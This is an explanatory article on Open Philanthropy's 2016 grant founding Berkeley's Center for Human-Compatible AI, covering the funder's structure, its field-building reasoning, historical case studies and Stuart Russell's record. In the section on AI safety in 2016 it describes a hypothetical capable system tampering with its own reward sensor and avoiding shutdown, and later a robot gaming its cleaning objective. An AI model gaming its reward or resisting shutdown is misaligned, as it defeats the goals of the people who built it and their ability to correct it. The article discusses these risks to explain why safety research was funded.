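# Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

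## What was the grant, and who were the parties to it?

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended that the University of California, Berkeley receive $5,555,550 over five years to set up the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). CHAI is a research group that works on AI safety, which is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, chiefly the harm that very capable future systems might do. The center depended on this grant to launch in August 2016, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has led it since then.

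*New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), an article about the launch written for the Future of Life Institute, describes the grant as the center's primary funding. The other funders it names are the institute itself, a nonprofit that had already paid for some of Russell's work, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

The main public record of the decision is Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, a write-up of a few pages. It gives the funder's own account of its reasons, and Berkeley staff reviewed it before publication. The grant's stated purpose was to support the launch of the center. Open Philanthropy expected an academic center to help establish AI safety research as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the topic and work on it. Funders call this field-building, which means paying for people, centers,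 students and meetings to help a research area grow, rather than to get one particular result. Accordingly, the write-up lists topics that the center "may focus on" but doesn't specify anything it had to deliver.

The university announced the launch on 29 August 2016 in a Berkeley News article by Jeffrey Norris, and CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points to that article. CHAI's notice of the grant, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), came out the same day and says the Open Philanthropy Project had "awarded" the money. Open Philanthropy itself used the word "recommended", which reflects how it worked as a funder.

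### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. According to Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, the project grew out of GiveWell Labs, a research arm that GiveWell opened in 2011 and that could consider any giving opportunity in any sector. GiveWell Labs partnered with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana (GiveWell, 2017). The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017, about nine months after the Berkeley launch.

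By then, the two halves of GiveWell worked differently. GiveWell proper advised many donors, large and small, and wanted proof that a charity worked. Open Philanthropy advised a few very rich donors, looked for causes that were important, neglected and tractable, and was comfortable with what Karnofsky called "debatable judgment calls". Funding a new research center on a hazard that did not yet exist was one of these. One of Karnofsky's reasons for the split was to keep the more debatable work from damaging GiveWell's reputation for caution.

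GiveWell's *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015), a board paper from the year before the grant, gives the clearest explanation of what "recommended" meant. GiveWell's staff did the research, and Good Ventures reviewed it and decided whether to pay. Everyone who worked on Open Philanthropy was a GiveWell employee, and Good Ventures covered half of the project's operating costs. Tuna, as president of Good Ventures, approved grants personally or, if they were large enough, sent them to the foundation's grants team or board.

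Good Ventures could formally refuse a recommendation, but it had very close ties to Open Philanthropy. Tuna also sat on Open Philanthropy's leadership team, so recommendations went for approval to someone who helped run the project that made them. The arrangement looks more like a foundation's program staff submitting a proposal to their own leadership than like an outside consultant advising a client. It is reasonable to say that Open Philanthropy chose Berkeley and Good Ventures provided the money.

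Open Philanthropy's independence in 2017 changed little about who made the grants. Karnofsky explained that the new company would employ staff but would not make grants itself. It would still send its recommendations to foundations or to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts. Good Ventures lists the later grants to the center in its own records, as *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

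Open Philanthropy took its present name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025, when it also announced a plan to advise many more donors besides Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By its own count, it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. The Berkeley grant was less than one seven-hundredth of that total, but it was a very large sum for its field in 2016.

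### AI safety in 2016

Open Philanthropy had begun in 2015 with *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The organisation called this a shallow investigation, a brief look at a subject to decide whether it deserved a longer one. The study covered two main kinds of danger. People might misuse powerful AI as a weapon or a means of social control, or the systems might cause a catastrophe by accident.

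The worry about accidents, which bears most on the Berkeley grant, is that a very capable system could pursue exactly the goal its designers wrote down when that goal is slightly wrong. The system need not be hostile or misunderstand its makers. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay with the same main title as the study, gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A program that learns Atari games this way uses the game score as its reward. A much more capable system, acting in the real world, could alter its own reward sensor so that it always shows the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. Mathematically, that is a correct solution. It might also never show up in testing, because only a sophisticated system with enough access to the world could carry it out. Karnofsky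 did not think that such risks applied to the AI of 2016.

Open Philanthropy called these systems transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within twenty years, but acknowledged that the estimate was highly debatable.

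Few people worked on any of this. The 2015 study listed five organisations:

| Organisation | Where | Money, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Independent nonprofit | $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | University of Oxford | About $1 million a year (2013) |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | University of Cambridge | New, no figure |
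| Future of Life Institute | Independent nonprofit, Boston | New, no figure |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence | Stanford University | New, no figure |

Spread evenly over its five years, the Berkeley grant comes to about $1.1 million a year, roughly what either of the two established institutes had to run on. (The Future of Life Institute had little of its own but was handing out a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to researchers elsewhere.)

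Three of the five organisations in the table were based at universities, so AI safety in those years was only partly the movement outside academia that people sometimes describe. The field lacked people who built AI systems for a living. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes studied threats to humanity in general, including AI. The Stanford project had only just begun a planned hundred-year study of how AI would affect people's lives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute did technical work, but it used more formal logic and philosophy than most machine-learning researchers would. In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky found "fairly little intersection" between the staff of the safety organisations and people with substantial experience of mainstream AI research.

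Most of the organisations were also connected to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how money or effort can do the most good, and then try to act on the answer. Many of its members give to the charities that GiveWell recommends. Others had concluded that the best use of resources was to prevent catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation, and AI was high on their list of concerns.

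Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy as also well connected in the effective altruism community, citing Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky considered the connection an advantage because many of those who had thought longest about AI risk were in the movement. In the same essay, he expressed a reservation, which he did not consider decisive, that the movement and a few close technical advisers might form an "echo chamber" that made the cause look more important than it was.

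There were signs of interest outside the circle. When the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for Musk's money in 2015, it received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. This suggests that many research groups would work on AI if somebody paid, but it is weak evidence that they were worried about it, since academics apply for grants on all sorts of subjects.

### Russell, the investigators and the center

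Stuart Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and had written the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In the years before the grant, he had become one of the few senior AI researchers to argue publicly that the field needed to work on safety.

Seven other academics joined the center at its launch, three of them at Berkeley and two each at Cornell and Michigan.

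| University | Computer science | Psychology and cognitive science |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel | Tom Griffiths |
| Cornell | Joseph Halpern, Bart Selman | – |
| Michigan | Satinder Singh Baveja, Michael Wellman | – |

Open Philanthropy described the seven together as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators". A principal investigator is the academic responsible for a research grant. The write-up doesn't specify which of the seven had that role, or how much money, if any, would go on to Cornell and Michigan. Griffiths is the only one from outside computer science. According to CHAI's *About* page, the work has to draw on the social sciences because what counts as beneficial depends on what humans are like.

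The University of California's *Research Units* defines a center as a small unit that furthers research in a designated field. Such units bring together researchers from different departments, train students and seek outside funding, but they need special permission to offer courses for credit. A campus chancellor can also let a group call itself a center without giving it the formal status of a research unit. The university has a category for research that spans several campuses, but it covers only the university's own campuses and national laboratories, so a partnership with Cornell and Michigan falls outside it.

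The ties between the three universities are therefore informal. The professors keep their posts in their own departments, and CHAI's *Our People* page introduces them by those posts. The center does not appear to be a separate legal entity, since CHAI's *Privacy Policy* lists the Regents of the University of California, the university's governing board, as responsible for personal data. Some people who work at CHAI have a different employer, most often the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside nonprofit that collaborates with the center.

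Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, described the center as having a headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. After four years it had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5. Russell left the work of the two branches, which the report calls "satellite groups", out of its list of research outputs, which suggests that what people called CHAI was mostly at Berkeley. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, placed the center within the Berkeley AI Research Lab and said that it relied on gifts from independent donors. A donor to a center like this pays mostly for students, postdocs, a few administrators and meetings, because the professors already have salaries.

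### Timeline

- 2015: Open Philanthropy publishes its preliminary study of risks from advanced AI.
- 6 May 2016: Karnofsky announces that these risks will be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year.
- August 2016: Open Philanthropy recommends $5,555,550 over five years for the new center, and Berkeley announces the launch on 29 August.
- November 2019: Open Philanthropy recommends a supplement of $200,000 over two years, for research by graduate students and postdocs.
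- January 2021: Open Philanthropy recommends a renewal for five more years. The amount, after an update in April 2024, stands at $11,955,246.

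## Why did Open Philanthropy want an academic center for AI safety?

Before funding the Berkeley center, Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund work on AI risk, and then whether a university was a good place for that work. Karnofsky publicly defended the first decision at length. Open Philanthropy published three short reasons for the second, along with one sentence about the history of philanthropy.

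### How AI risk became a priority

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about advanced AI in 2007 but did not act on it for years. He explained why in a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The people making the case, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had few endorsements from anyone with relevant credentials. Karnofsky assumed that such an important subject would have real experts somewhere, and that they had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish.

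Karnofsky looked for the counterarguments and did not find them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and gathered that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or were afraid of looking unserious. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of machines far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of favourable attention, Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", and Karnofsky found none of the criticisms compelling. A conference on AI risk in Puerto Rico in January 2015 convinced him that his earlier view had been wrong.

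Karnofsky concluded that the experts he had been waiting for did not exist. AI risk did not belong to any academic field, because it mixed technical and social questions and had little to do with any near-term problem. His evidence for this was mostly anecdotal: friends' impressions of their colleagues and the reception of one book. He did not connect the lack of a field to Berkeley in the essay, but it is a reason to fund a university center, because somebody has to build a field before a funder can pay its members to work on a problem.

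Open Philanthropy's 2015 study considered the objection that early work might prove redundant if the main dangers were decades away, because other people might do the important work later, when they could see the problem clearly. The staff answered that a research effort takes years to grow and might need to be mature well before the technology arrives. They also guessed that technical research was less likely than work on law or policy to lead to premature regulation, which they wanted to avoid. They left open whether a funder could develop the field by paying for PhD students, postdocs and fellowships.

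### A first attempt at funding academics

Open Philanthropy first funded academic AI safety research on a large scale through the Future of Life Institute. The institute planned to give out about $6 million of Elon Musk's donation in its first round. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy staff read the first-round applications with help from their adviser Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, and found more good proposals than $6 million would cover, so they added $1,186,000. The programme funded 37 projects, at an average of roughly $190,000 each.

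Nobody had previously invited mainstream academics to apply for money specifically for AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's staff worried that rejecting talented applicants would put them off the subject. The staff also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. That would normally count against a grant, but they did not consider it a major concern because they cared about the field's overall development as well as research results.

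The programme had weaknesses that a larger and longer grant could avoid. The institute advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants told GiveWell they were considering withdrawing. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between rounds, and deep learning, the most active area of AI at the time, had fewer projects than its importance warranted. GiveWell thought the small sums might be part of the reason but had not been able to ask the people who withdrew. The projects also lasted three years at most, shorter than a typical American PhD. Open Philanthropy did not cite these weaknesses when it made its five-year grant to a single center at Berkeley a year later, so the link is only an inference.

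### The case Karnofsky made in May 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether funding could lead to progress) to AI risk, and announced a larger "bet" on it than on any other cause that year. The bet consisted mainly of senior staff time, which was then scarcer than money.

Karnofsky considered AI risk important even though he did not think a catastrophic accident was likely. He thought transformative AI might arrive soon enough, and change enough, for even an unlikely catastrophe to outweigh the problems Open Philanthropy worked on in US policy. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that figure, and highly confident that it would yield an estimate of at least 1%.

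Karnofsky had two kinds of evidence for this. One was a survey of leading AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which asked when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He gave the survey little weight because he suspected that most people had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had tried to list the major unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly needed decades of trial and error. The views of these advisers and three other early-career researchers averaged 10% or more.

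The 10% estimate had a narrow base for a number that mattered so much. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers were close friends of his, relatively junior, and not a representative sample of the field. He wrote that without the estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but not such a high priority. He also rejected funding work on a scenario merely because nobody could prove that its probability was tiny. He wanted a probability large enough to reason about, and 10% met that standard.

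Karnofsky considered AI safety neglected. He observed that Musk had moved on to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI laboratory, and that no other private funder of similar size was working on the problem. Machine learning researchers also had little professional incentive to take it up. He was less sure it would stay neglected, because several rich AI laboratories had said they wanted to reduce the risks and might end up doing all the relevant work themselves.

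Karnofsky's biggest reservation had always been tractability. Transformative AI could easily be more than a hundred years away, and the methods used by then might be so different that nothing from 2016 would apply. He had previously put a lot of weight on this argument, but he now thought it mattered less in the scenario that worried him most, in which the technology arrived within twenty years. His advisers had also shown him concrete problems that researchers could start on, such as how to keep a system from tampering with its own reward and how to make it notice when its surroundings have changed too much for its training to be reliable.

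Karnofsky's fallback argument, which applies directly to the Berkeley grant, was that funding technical work would help build the field. Even if the work of the next few years proved useless, he argued, funding it would produce a larger number of capable people who had thought about the problem. This makes the case more robust but also harder to disprove, since failed research would still count as training. Karnofsky qualified the argument by saying he thought the field would grow best if the people in it were doing good and plausibly useful work.

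He listed his reservations in the same essay. The whole effort might be futile, or catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent, making early work look like a waste. Publicity might encourage alarmist reporting and bad regulation. He also feared that pushing particular lines of research without the support of leading AI researchers would make people take the subject less seriously, although 25 conversations with researchers that spring had left him slightly more optimistic.

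The "echo chamber" worry deserves more weight than Karnofsky gave it. The Future of Life Institute grant shows how small the circle was. GiveWell disclosed that Dewey, who helped run the institute's programme before joining Open Philanthropy, was a friend and former colleague of an analyst who helped decide to fund it. Two of the proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose former director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then a research analyst at GiveWell. People who already agreed with one another did most of the checking. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but an academic center could at least bring in researchers from outside that circle.

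### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy could act on such uncertain arguments because it did not expect most of its grants to succeed. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the organization was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. For example, he considered a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths, and otherwise no effect, to be as good as one certain to prevent 500, since their expected value is the same.

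He cited two historical examples as evidence that long shots are worth funding. The Rockefeller Foundation's money for agricultural research led to the Green Revolution, in which new crop varieties greatly increased harvests in poor countries. A single donor, Katharine McCormick, paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Cari Tuna used the same examples in a recent interview with Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving still expects a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

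Famous successes don't show how often such bets fail. In December 2016, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* to anyone who would study the question. Open Philanthropy's own view has softened a little since then. One of its leaders recalled in the Stanford Social Innovation Review expecting the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but had come to think that good ones could fall anywhere in between.

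The Berkeley grant was part safe bet and part gamble. A major university would almost certainly use the money to support students and postdocs and publish papers. The gamble was on whether those people would affect the safety of a technology that did not yet exist. Hits-based giving can justify that gamble, but it is not a reason to prefer a center to any other long shot.

### Why a university

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for wanting the center:

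- Researchers who were curious about AI safety would find it much easier to discuss the subject and learn about it, and some might make a career of it.
- Researchers who already worked on AI safety might be able to spend more of their time on it and do better work.
- A well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI.

Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, wrote that a funder who wants a research field needs several "chickens and eggs" at once. A student can't easily write a thesis on AI safety without a professor to supervise it, and a professor has little reason to move into the area without students who want to work on it. Both need workshops where other people will criticise their work and agree on which problems matter, but a workshop needs enough professors and students to attend. Because each depends on the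 others, the field may never start, even if many people would like to join it. A center can solve this problem by paying for professors, students and workshops together in one place.

Dewey also explained that this approach particularly suited technical research because people with the right skills already worked in university departments of AI and machine learning, where Open Philanthropy could fund them directly. Open Philanthropy could find no academic field that was a natural fit for research on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, and Dewey admitted that "we're not really sure how to build this field". This may explain why the first big academic grant went to computer scientists, even though Karnofsky's essay had also called for more institutions to work on policy.

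Dewey thought that training PhD students, though slow, was among the best ways to address a worry about the next twenty years, even if transformative AI came early. The students already had most of the necessary skills and could start at once. He also saw a practical advantage in aiming to grow the field. A funder can count researchers and judge the quality of their work, and so learn which grants are helping, but nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future of civilisation. A field can grow without making anything safer, however, and Dewey acknowledged that it was "not a sure thing" that growing the field was the right strategy.

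Much of this reasoning would support other grants equally well. Open Philanthropy could have given the same money to professors at several universities, or paid students directly through fellowships. Karnofsky had listed academic centers alongside workshops, calls for proposals and support for individual researchers, without ranking them. Separate grants would have introduced the subject to more departments, while a center gives newcomers an obvious place to go and brings together enough people to talk every day. Open Philanthropy's third reason best supports choosing a center, because a named institute at Berkeley is more visible to the rest of the profession than a few scattered grants.

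### Do successful fields start with centers?

The only outside evidence Open Philanthropy offered was historical. Based on an investigation still in progress, it had the "impression" that funding new academic centers was "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields". It did not name any fields as examples.

Muehlhauser was carrying out that investigation, and the results appeared a year after the grant in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017). He listed possible cases using Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, an almanac of American giving, suggestions from colleagues and his own knowledge. He then chose cases that resembled AI safety as it looked in mid-2016 and had good written histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others much more quickly, and warned that he was more likely to be wrong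 about them. At least one case was probably available before the grant, since his main source on geriatrics was a conversation dated April 2016.

Bioethics is the best example of centers helping to build a field. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants raised new moral questions, and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, made relying on doctors look inadequate. The medical profession mostly did not want to spend time on the subject, so philosophers and theologians took it up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, an independent institute that soon published the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate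 students, and its early staff wrote two of the field's most influential documents.

The effect on medicine was large. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s, and believed the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists. He also thought they "got lucky", because doctors had left a gap that courts and government commissions needed somebody to fill. In Europe, according to a history by Robert Baker that Muehlhauser quotes, medical societies kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier figures.

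AI safety in 2016 had a similar gap, if Karnofsky was right that the subject belonged to no existing field. But bioethicists took authority away from doctors, many of whom resented it, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted machine-learning researchers to accept safety as part of their own work. So although the history of bioethics is good evidence that a center can start a new subject, it is rather poor evidence that a center can win over a neighboring profession.

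**Geriatrics**, the medical care of old people, grew from inside a profession. In the early 1980s it already had journals, textbooks and professional societies in the United States, but was small for a country whose population was about to age. The John A. Hartford Foundation dropped most of its other work to build the field. It paid for new centers, doctoral students, research, and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with its grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject.

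By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants in geriatrics, worth $451 million. Muehlhauser had little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, although some of the grants had disappointing results. The total is about eighty times the Berkeley grant, and centers were one of many things the foundation funded, so this case doesn't show how much the centers contributed. The exam questions may have contributed as much, and AI safety had no equivalent because machine-learning researchers don't need a licence.

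**Law and economics**, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is a closer match to the Berkeley grant in cost and method. The legal scholar Henry Manne founded the field's first law-school center and ran economics courses for law professors and judges. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began funding programmes and centers at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow, and Stanford, Berkeley, Columbia and several more added their own between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, or more than $9 million in 2017 dollars.

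This is what Open Philanthropy hoped for in its third reason, in which a prestigious university makes a subject respectable and others imitate it. But the Olin centers came later in their field's development. Law and economics had begun at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and it was already becoming part of mainstream legal scholarship when the centers opened. They spread a successful idea to more schools, while the Berkeley center had to help make AI safety respectable in the first place.

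Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that went badly. Advocates of **molecular nanotechnology** proposed tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom, and advocates of **cryonics** freeze people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Philanthropists sustained both fields for decades, but neither won much acceptance among scientists. In both, the advocates sought publicity before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed. The scientists responded by excluding them. By one cryonicist's account, researchers who study the effects of cold on living tissue changed the bylaws of their professional society to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

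AI safety in 2016 uncomfortably resembled cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. A popular book and a famous billionaire had made the subject well known before many people had worked on it, and few of its organisations had close ties to machine learning. The comparison makes putting the work in a respected computer science department look like a sensible precaution. However, Muehlhauser was very unsure that bad relations with scientists had held back cryonics and nanotechnology, which may have failed to grow simply because their central claims are doubtful.

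Even a much longer list of successes would not show that centers cause success, because failed fields may have had early academic centers just as often. Muehlhauser drew many of his cases from lists of philanthropic achievements, where failures seldom appear, and he did not compare fields that had centers with similar fields that lacked them. Success could also lead to centers, since universities are more willing to house a subject that is already doing well. American environmentalism grew without the help of an academic center, relying mostly on members and small donors, but it was a campaign for political change and so a poor model for a branch of computer science.

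Karnofsky had an answer to a broader version of this objection. In Open Philanthropy's account of how his views changed, he doubted that philanthropy's great successes were just the lucky few from an enormous number of attempts, because so many came from a handful of the largest foundations. That is some reason to think that skilled funders can choose projects that will succeed, but it doesn't show which of their methods worked, since those foundations funded many kinds of things at once.

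Muehlhauser's conclusion was more modest than the sentence in the grant write-up. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious ways to build an academic field, and that these often worked. He listed centers alongside workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and calls for proposals. He did not try to rank these methods, although a funder with $5.5 million to spend would most have wanted that comparison.

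## Why did Open Philanthropy bet on Stuart Russell?

Open Philanthropy explained its choice of Russell by writing that supporting his work in general was "likely to be beneficial". He seemed to its staff "more focused on reducing potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic" they knew of, and particularly on the risks that most concerned Open Philanthropy. They also saw him as "an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field".

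Open Philanthropy described these as its impressions. It didn't name any other candidate or anyone who had vouched for Russell. Most of what it said can still be compared with what Russell had done by August 2016.

### Russell's standing in 2016

Russell studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the faculty at Berkeley, where he came to hold an endowed chair in engineering. Quanta Magazine's 2015 interview with him, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, credits him with more than 200 papers. Some of his early research dealt with a problem in the usual definition of rationality, which requires a machine to weigh every possible sequence of actions into the future. No computer can do that, so Russell wanted to know how a machine could still decide well. A chess program, for example, looks about a dozen moves ahead and estimates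 how good each resulting position is.

Other researchers thought highly of this work. In 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, the leading international prize for AI researchers under 35. The author note in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also lists fellowships of the main American societies for AI, computing and science as a whole, and a chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014.

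His textbook with Norvig reached many more people. More than 600 universities in 60 countries adopted the first edition, according to InformIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the sales page for the second. Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, gives a figure of over 1,300 colleges and universities. A good many of the people working in AI in 2016 had probably learned the basics from Russell, though adoption figures don't show how many students read the book or what they thought of him.

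He had also trained researchers who became prominent. His doctoral students Eric Xing and Shlomo Zilberstein both became professors of computer science. Daphne Koller, who worked with him as a postdoc, co-founded the online-course company Coursera.

### What he had said about AI risk

Russell's interest in the subject predated all five organisations that Open Philanthropy found working on it in 2015. The first edition of the textbook, from 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?", which he wrote because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking about the question. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop on it called "The Big Picture". It left him with the impression that most of the field was not interested, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

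Russell became much more vocal in 2014. He wrote an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which appeared in the Huffington Post in April and the Independent in May. They warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). They compared the experts' attitude to hearing that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and replying "OK, call us when you get here".

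Russell gave a more technical argument that November. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) had dismissed the fear of superintelligent machines as a religious idea expressed in technical terms, and the online magazine Edge invited replies. Russell replied that the danger lay in giving machines slightly wrong goals, not in machines becoming conscious or evil. In his mathematical explanation, the designer gives a machine a utility function, a formula that scores how good each outcome is.

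If the formula depends on only *k* of the *n* quantities the machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because the formula doesn't penalize this. If one of those quantities matters to people, the result may be disastrous. Russell called this the value alignment problem, and wanted AI researchers to aim for machines that were "provably aligned with human values".

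*Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported his view that the case for concern required only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of catastrophe. In an essay for Edge, Russell criticised AI researchers for treating the utility function as somebody else's responsibility. He was early in talking about "alignment" but not alone, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2014 a research agenda on "aligning" superintelligence with human interests.

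In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and was the first to sign it. The letter had over 8,000 signatures by the time he and his colleagues published the accompanying research priorities. Their document covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and then machines that surpass people. For that last possibility they asked for only a "modest investment", reasoning that people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. They also objected to critics calling their agenda "anti-AI".

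### Earlier talks with the funder

Open Philanthropy's staff had been talking to Russell for at least two and a half years before the grant. In February 2014, he spoke with Alexander Berger, an analyst at GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. Russell told them that some AI researchers considered long-term risk a subject for science fiction, and others took concern about it as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology. He thought they had misjudged their own interests, because society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe, and reckless use could lose all the benefits.

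He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks. He suggested a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen people. He expected it would then take a few years to publish a framework and get some useful results. Government science agencies might pay for a full research programme after that, but he thought they were unlikely to do so earlier. A private donor could fund the work until then, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy later did, though on a much larger scale than a retreat.

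GiveWell's notes don't mention a grant or a center. Open Philanthropy said it had discussed with Russell a possible grant for his work "several times", but gave no dates. It said talks about a Berkeley center became more concrete only after it made AI risk a priority for 2016. It seems to have chosen to support Russell well before it settled on a project. That would fit its general approach, since Karnofsky had written in May that building a field meant supporting groups "based largely on their leadership and mission" rather than on their immediate plans.

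### Few people were both senior and worried

Open Philanthropy's main argument for Russell was that he combined two things that rarely went together. That argument holds only if few people combined them and a new center needed such a person in charge.

GiveWell published conversations from early 2014 with three senior computer scientists, including Russell. *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) records a talk with the head of Carnegie Mellon's machine-learning department. In *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State, described the AI community as concerned about the possible risks to society. That is more encouraging than what Russell had said two months earlier, though Dietterich may have had a wider range of risks in mind.

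Russell recommended four other people to talk to. Only two of them, Bart Selman of Cornell and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, were mainstream AI academics. The others were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Selman and Horvitz had chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the field's professional association in 2008–09, but as Russell remembered it, the panel mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to worry about.

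Open Philanthropy claimed that, of the senior academics who had taken an interest, Russell was the most focused on the risks, and his record makes that believable. None of the others had drafted the open letter or had been raising the question in the field's standard textbook for two decades. It is harder to judge whether the staff had looked widely enough, because they did not publish some of their conversations and "of whom we are aware" covers only the people they had come across.

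His commitment also weakens the case for the grant in one respect, because he would probably have worked on the problem without it. That would be a serious objection if the grant had been meant to change Russell's own work. But the money was mostly for other people's time, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center of this kind without substantial new funding.

### Could his reputation make the subject respectable?

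The hope that a center would establish AI safety within machine learning depended heavily on Russell's reputation. Researchers judge whether a subject is serious partly by who works on it, and most of the people who had worked on AI safety had little standing in AI. The argument holds only if Russell's involvement would improve the subject's reputation faster than it damaged his own.

Russell was well placed to present the problem as ordinary engineering. His textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its dirt container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A student can understand this mistake without having an opinion about superintelligence, and Russell worried about the same kind of mistake in far more capable machines.

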